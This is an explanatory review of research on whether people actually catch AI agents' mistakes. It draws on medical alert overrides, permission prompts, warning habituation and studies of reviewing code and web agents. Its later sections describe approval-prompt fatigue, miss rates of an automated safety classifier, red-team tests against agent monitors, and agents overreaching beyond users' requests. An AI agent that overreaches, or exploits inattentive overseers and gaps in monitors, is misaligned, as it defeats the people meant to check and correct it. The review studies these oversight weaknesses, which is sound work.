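After about a year, the override rate started to climb. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12 months, and it rose more among doctors who got more alerts. Habituation would explain this, though changes in the patients or the software's rules might have contributed. If habituation was the cause, people can get used to unobtrusive text, not only to pop-ups.

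How often doctors overrode alerts varied with the patient's condition and the type of alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors in the same hospital's emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick. They overrode 52% of allergy alerts and 65% of dose alerts. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents, which is surprising if people override alerts because they already know the information in them.

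Little randomized evidence shows whether passive or interruptive alerts work better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts during prescribing. Only four used purely passive alerts, and all four reported a benefit, but none was a randomized trial. Overall, 50 of the 56 nonrandomized studies reported better prescribing, compared with eight of the 13 randomized trials, so nonrandomized studies probably exaggerate how well alerts work. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes a randomized trial of 82 US cardiologists in which neither an active nor a passive prompt changed how often they prescribed cholesterol-lowering statins.

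### Fewer alerts, and stronger ones for serious risks

Another approach, called tiering, is to sort alerts by severity, so that alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations look different from routine ones or are harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared the logs of two hospitals, one with tiering and one without. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiering and 34% of them at the other.

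This difference is very large, but the researchers didn't assign the hospitals to a system, and the staff may have differed in other ways. A perfect score is also hard to interpret, because if the software blocks an order, every doctor "accepts" the alert, including those who don't read it.

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* describes a more careful trial, in which Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues limited drug interaction alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units to high-risk combinations. Patients in intensive care often need drugs that interact, and staff already monitor them closely, so many standard alerts are useless there. The researchers introduced the new system in one group of units after another, in random order, so that they could compare each unit with itself before the change and with units that were still waiting. *Computerised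 decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12%. However, four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all.

A single well-chosen interruption can also have a large effect. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes a pop-up for clinicians treating outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. At first the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it. When the clinics turned it on, the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, so most still didn't get it. Sinusitis care that the alert didn't target hardly changed, so a general improvement in care probably doesn't explain the rise. Clinicians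 took a median of seven seconds to respond. This before-and-after study compared an interruptive alert with no visible alert, so it can't show whether a passive message would have worked as well.

### A trial that blocked the order

The strongest option is a hard stop, which blocks an order until the doctor does something more than click. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a hard stop that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. It applied to orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. Clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". They could get around the block by phoning the pharmacist or entering one specific reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia.

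The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 residents and nurse practitioners to the hard stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. The goal was for clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. They met it after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and in 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered an alert. The hard stop worked best in the first three months and its effect then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

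The university's ethics board had questioned whether it was right to deny the control group an alert that seemed so obviously useful. It later halted the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone.

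The hard-stop group had 111 desired responses, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate, so the alert produced roughly 85 more. It also caused four delays. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had established how many of the blocked combinations would have caused bleeding. Penn Medicine reported that the hospitals continued to have a pharmacist call when someone ordered both drugs. A pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the antibiotic and treat an urgent case differently, whereas the pop-up had only one built-in exception.

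### Alerts for people who oversee agents

The best-supported lesson for agents is to keep false alarms rare. The same arithmetic applies to any rare error, and the Dutch trial suggests that a shorter list of alerts can make care safer. But false alarms will be harder to reduce with agents. Hospitals can buy a database of dangerous drug pairs and cut it down to the ones that matter, while no such list exists for agents' mistakes.

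An alert should also reach someone who can still change the decision and has time to do so. Suppose an office worker's agent is about to delete old records from a database that another department owns. The worker can dismiss the alert in a second but may not know whether anyone needs the records. The junior doctor who was only entering a senior colleague's orders was in a similar position. The department that owns the database would be a better recipient. This is worth testing, though, because sending messages to experts in the Michigan trial didn't produce more changes overall.

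Linking an alert to an action also seems promising. In the fruit fly analysis, an alert could have read "average uses 1 fly" and included a button to recalculate with all the flies. The medical evidence for such buttons is only suggestive, and none of these studies tested them on people overseeing an agent. A button also makes bad advice easier to accept, and the Seoul doctors sometimes changed a sound prescription because of an irrelevant alert.

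Doctors were often right to override alerts because they had information about the patient that the software lacked. An agent's user may have no such advantage, especially if they delegated the task because they didn't know how to do it. High override rates might therefore be more worrying for agents' alerts than for drug alerts, but the medical studies can't show whether this is so.

Hard stops could also cause different problems for AI agents than they do in medicine. Many tasks can wait an hour without harm, but an agent that stops at 6 p.m. may do nothing until its user comes back the next morning. A developer who adds a hard stop would need to provide a quick way to reach someone with authority to lift it, and to record the delays it causes as carefully as the errors it prevents.

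The developer should also keep checking after the user responds. In Seoul, the log recorded an alert as followed when the doctor deleted the order, even if the same drug was back on the patient's chart the next day. Similarly, counting how often users refuse an agent's actions would not show whether a user allowed the same action an hour later, or whether the agent got the same result with a different command.

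## Do people read the approval prompts of AI agents?

Many people approve an agent's requests without reading them closely. In an experiment with more than a thousand paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. We can't tell from the number of approvals whether anybody read the requests, just as we can't tell from doctors' high override rates whether they ignored the alerts. Phones and web browsers asked people for permission long before agents did, and studies of those requests give some idea of what to expect.

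### Permission lists on phones

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted, such as reading text messages, on the last screen before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched people and asked them what was on the screen they had just passed. Of 24 people, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to look but had stopped. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it.

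Most of them would not have fully understood the list even if they had read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half the answers were at least partly right. Still, 20% of the people in the observed group could describe a specific occasion when they had canceled an installation because of its permissions.

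### Warnings that people heeded

Web browser warnings worked much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during two months of ordinary browsing. These warnings filled the whole page, and users had to click through them to reach the site. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and forged websites.

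SSL warnings appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity. Firefox users continued past 33% of them and Chrome users past 70%. Firefox required three clicks and then remembered the user's decision, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Users chose their own browser, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference. But Akhawe and Felt found other signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

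False alarms probably mattered too. Nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, but harmless sites with a faulty setup triggered many of the SSL warnings. Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, which is a discouraging sign for approval prompts in coding agents.

People who write about agents sometimes overstate how badly these warnings worked. For example, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) states that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Click-through rates were around 90% in some older laboratory tests, but lower in the 2013 field data.

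### How quickly attention fades

Brain scans suggest that people start getting used to warnings almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how people's attention to warnings changed over a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, looking at warnings and ordinary software screens while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The average number of places where their eyes paused on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

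People don't normally view 260 images a day inside a scanner, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps from it each weekday. Before every download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told students never to accept four of these, including permission to charge their credit card or delete their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule and were warned that they could lose course credit for breaking it.

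The students refused 87% of the forbidden requests at first. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those randomly assigned to warnings that kept changing their appearance still refused 76%. Some of the decline may have come from impatience, or from learning that nothing bad happened. But both groups had the same reasons to react in these ways, so the 21-point gap between them was probably due to the changing design. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and a busy coding agent can show that many within minutes.

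Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In the experiments in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or having people respond to them in a different way, reduced this effect. If an agent asks to delete a database in the same box, with the same buttons, that it used when asking to list files, the user could easily confuse the two requests.

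### What users approve and switch off

Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems on the market as of April 2026. They note that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of its plans. An earlier post put the approval rate at 93%.

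The same August post describes how users avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. In addition, 62% had either turned off all permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users hadn't already switched off.

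*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the command runs a script, approving it permits everything in the script, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

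Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as changing a database or reading passwords. Of these people, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. This was nearly as common among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among everyone else (67%). Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

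Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use might lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also reported approving more without close review. People who inspected diffs were more careful about several of the riskiest types of action, perhaps because they were used to looking at specific changes.

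The survey also suggests why people reject so many plans. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. Developers can naturally correct the first three problems when they review a plan. Plans are also rarer than commands and use ordinary language. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects much more than attention, and we can't tell from it whether users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

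### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August post also describes an experiment with seeded errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, though not what it was measuring. They worked in a test environment with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.)

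The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
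| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had spotted these at the same rate as the others, so they mostly caught dangers that the classifier could already detect.

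This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might read more carefully if it left them only a few prompts to answer, or less carefully if they assumed it had already checked.

The detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is a likely reason, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about five out of six did so even early on. They may already have had habits from years of similar prompts, or read the command without understanding it.

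The testers may also not have cared, because the code wasn't theirs. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. In the online banking experiment with the missing padlock, 53% of all participants went past the final warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better than these testers, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier.

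The comparison also favors the classifier in some ways. Anthropic published it to justify a change to its product, and "clearly dangerous" commands are what the company built the classifier to stop. The results don't include how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands. The difference in detection is so large that routine approval is hard to defend as the main safeguard, but the difference may be smaller for subtler mistakes.

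Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

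On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on at first. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

Some users still ask for prompts when the stakes are high. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck describes three of Anthropic's customers, including Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, and the software company Gusto. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks comments on colleagues' work before they go out. An engineer at Gusto checks every action that affects live systems. Anthropic sells the product and chose these success stories, but they show that people can keep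 a few prompts for actions they care about without accepting hundreds of others.

### What automated review misses

In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic explains that agents can read files and edit them within the project without review by the classifier, partly because users can undo the edits. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.

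It works in two stages. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone would have stopped 8.5%, while both stages together stopped 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from about 7% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full system could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

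In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user could immediately clarify whether they had agreed, if they read the approval prompt.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of example to argue for human approval. They argue that a request often leaves out facts about what the person wants, and no model can recover facts it was never given. A second model may also share the weaknesses of the one it checks. But they think current prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want software to screen actions so that people judge only the uncertain ones.

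Screening could greatly increase the share of approval prompts that involve a dangerous action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed those 48, about one in six would be dangerous. At present, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually tells the agent to find another way instead of asking the user.

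Independent tests have also found weaknesses in automated review. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against simulated attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic improved it. In tests by another company, Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode failed, but the models resisted nearly all such attempts even without safeguards, so the result gives little evidence about the classifier. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to watch its own agents.

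The experiment with testers doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes in person, because few of the testers seem to have reviewed the command carefully. A flaw in a classifier can also affect all its users at once, while one person's lapse affects only that person's work.

### Prompts that people did read

People were much more selective in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount.

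One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
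|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved each action let through 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the overreaching ones, so they can't have been approving everything automatically. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach. Thirty of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes, because a person might welcome a call they hadn't thought to request.

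These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, in a little over two minutes, and could understand each one without technical knowledge. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants often had reason to refuse. People overseeing a coding agent that asks about hundreds of harmless commands have none of these advantages.

The automated review group is a small test of whether screening makes people more careful. Seven of their ten prompts were overreach. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that saw everything, but approved slightly more of the overreach. The extra time may only mean that the prompts left after screening were harder to judge. The model flagged every case of overreach, but people approved nearly half of them. A reviewer that blocks flagged actions can therefore give very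 different protection from one that passes them to the user.

Rules written in advance worked worst, mainly because people avoided committing to a decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and in the other categories "never" would also have blocked useful actions.

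It isn't clear why this group approved more of the overreach it was asked about. Writing rules might have made people feel protected, but they saw only prompts their own rules had produced, so the comparison doesn't fairly test that idea. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. All three groups felt equally in control.

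Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm them. This would cut prompts without requiring people to foresee every case. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A rule learned from unread prompts would keep allowing actions the user never considered.

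## Does looking at an agent's work mean noticing its errors?

People can look straight at an error without noticing it. In a 2026 experiment, programmers failed to fix 43 of 71 defects that researchers had planted in an agent's code, although they nearly always did some checking of their own. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss something when they are looking for something else or when what they need to find is rare.

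### A gorilla in a lung scan

Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked right at it. The four who noticed the gorilla presumably looked at it too, which would mean that only a quarter of the 16 who looked at it noticed it.

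A gorilla isn't a medical finding, so missing it did no harm. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint-matching task, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the larger version. Robson and Tangen see this kind of miss as a sign of skill, because they think experts filter out whatever is irrelevant to the task.

Attention filters things out before anyone knows whether they matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five studies of the problem in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was one a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass. An overseer checking whether an agent's totals add up could miss a line showing that the agent sent the file to the wrong person.

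### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching many images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when fewer images contain one, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the same tendency in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

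As an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer therefore becomes more likely to miss each remaining error. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and the overseer misses errors at the 2005 rates. The overseer misses 35 of the 500 errors if half the reports are wrong, and three of the ten if 1% are wrong. Fewer errors go unnoticed with the better agent, but the detection rate drops from 93% to 70%. For the same reason, researchers who plant many errors in an experiment will probably measure a higher detection rate than overseers achieve in ordinary work.

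Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that people who seldom find anything get into the habit of answering too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. If that were the whole explanation, a short delay and an undo button would help a lot.

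*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the targets. It mixed in short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms.

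In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. An undo button would do little to help someone whose attention had drifted.

All of this work used pictures that people search in seconds. An agent's errors are mostly in text, code and reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to them, though the direction of the effect probably does.

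### Seventy-one silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether people who check an agent's work notice its errors. They asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch.

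The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart and breathing signals. One person never worked on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases.

In a billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from what each member owed, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

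Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases got.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant did some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| The check addressed a risk in this particular task | 40 | 62% |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 | 86% |
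| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%.

Most of the loss came from checks that were too general. In 23 cases, participants used checks like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One said of the supplied tests and automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned this, and found the defect by trying input that did.

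In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen and didn't realize what it meant. These cases are the most similar to the radiologists who looked at the gorilla or the airline pilots who looked at a mode label without understanding it. Far more often, participants never produced the evidence, so looking at their test results for longer would not have helped.

The faulty line was in the editor the whole time, so in the formula for the four steps between an error and its correction, all of this affects the chance of noticing an error after looking. For code, that chance depends on thinking of what could go wrong, finding a way to test it, and reading the result correctly.

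Some defects were much harder to fix than others. Participants fixed nine of 12 in the billing task but only one of 12 in a task that merged overlapping class times. In that task, the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. It differed from correct code by a single equals sign. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

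More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who often delegate to agents had apparently not learned to check them any better.

Detection rates in real work could be higher or lower than these. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully. But four of every six tasks had a defect, far more than most people would tolerate from an agent they use every day. If rare errors are harder to catch in code too, these programmers would miss a larger share of them at work.

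### Signs that someone has caught an error

Dissanayake and colleagues compared several signs an employer could use, instead of planting errors, to tell whether an overseer is catching mistakes. The most obvious sign, the overseer's own confidence, was nearly useless. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a silent defect got through (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was almost as high for the defects that got through as for those participants fixed.

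Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect but not the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task they got right, and only one rated themselves less thorough. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough were not reliably more thorough than others.

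Time was a stronger sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that gap must result from finding the defect, because the time includes repairing it, so making everyone spend ten minutes on each review wouldn't necessarily bring the same improvement.

Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs. An employer who measured engagement by steady typing would have rated participants as less engaged when they succeeded.

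Participants made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) on tasks in which they fixed the defect, about 147 a minute compared with 167 on tasks in which they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and not the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task they got right. The overall difference probably reflected the kinds of people who caught defects, since people's eyes move at different rates whatever they are doing.

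These measurements describe how participants' eyes moved but not which line of code they rested on, so the data can't show how many people looked directly at the faulty line and still missed the error. The heart and breathing signals changed gradually as participants settled into the session, but didn't differ between success and failure.

### Alert for one task

In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said that a visible mistake made them start checking again. One said an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested how long this renewed care lasts. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

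The second group had only six people. Even if we treat their 11 cases as independent, the true rate could be as high as 41%. It is also unclear how much the visible failure helped, because participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure, not much below 12 in 24. The rate after a correct task is the surprising one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment.

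Participants showed a clearer improvement between the first three tasks and the last three. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did some extra checking in about nine cases out of ten in both halves, but the share of defects they recognized rose from 31% to 54%.

One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". This feedback resembles the one remedy that worked for rare targets, which was to show people many targets and tell them how they had done. But everyone in the experiment got the feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed, and even after learning about their earlier mistakes, they were nearly as sure of the code they got wrong as of the code they got right.

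### Watching an agent use the web

Code doesn't change while someone reads it, but an agent working in a browser changes the page every few seconds. Its overseer has to follow both the page and the agent's account of it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with web pages designed to manipulate visitors, such as one with a consent box ticked in advance. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings. The screen showed the agent's plan as text on one half and the browser on the other. Participants could pause the recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip ahead to object.

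Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product it had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Tang and colleagues call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunneling". They had no eye tracker, so their evidence for it comes from watching and interviewing people. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no 66% of the time after supervising the agent and 59% of the time after doing a task alone.

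Yet participants fell for fewer of the tricks when supervising than when working alone. They avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often, four equally often and two less often. With settings chosen in advance, the share who avoided harm rose from 33% to 80%. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so it is rough.

They managed this partly by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from tricks they hadn't noticed, so an overseer can prevent an error without spotting it, but this approach also ends some tasks that were going well. Operator may also have helped, because the researchers had chosen it as the best of six agents at avoiding manipulation.

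*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) tested whether explaining each action solves the guessing problem, using an eye tracker and 72 people who used a shopping assistant. Sometimes the assistant only recommended products, and sometimes it filled the cart, applied a coupon and chose the shipping itself. About half the participants saw a short preview of what the assistant would do and why. The others saw only a brief statement of each action.

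People who got previews spent almost five seconds longer per task looking at the chat. When the assistant acted by itself, they also looked at the updated cart about a third of a second sooner. But they didn't look back and forth between the chat and the cart more often, and they reversed the assistant's choices about as often as people without previews.

Previews also made people trust the assistant more. The self-reports need some caution, because the paper reports an average of 5.18 for one group on a scale that ends at five. A bigger problem for our question is that the study planted no errors in the assistant's work, so we can't tell whether people who looked sooner would have caught a wrong item in the cart, or whether the extra trust would have led them to accept it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did test people on real errors and found that they missed small but consequential ones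 in a long display of the agent's steps.

Telling people that an AI did the work doesn't seem to change how they look at it very much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study 32 people reviewing code that was either labelled as written by a language model or unlabelled. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly. In the experiment with silent defects, longer reviews had better results, but they also included better-aimed checks, whereas a label may only make reviews longer.

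An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues combined eye tracking with brain imaging. According to the summary in *An Eye for Trust* (2026), people reviewed code differently, and with different biases, depending on who they thought had written it.

### Doctors and bad advice

Medical researchers have recorded doctors' gaze while an AI gave them wrong advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, from before agents were in common use. Intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician examined the patient and chose doses of two treatments before a screen showed an AI's recommended doses, along with four kinds of explanation.

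The researchers had made up the advice. Two of the six recommendations each physician saw were unsafe because a dose was far too high or too low.

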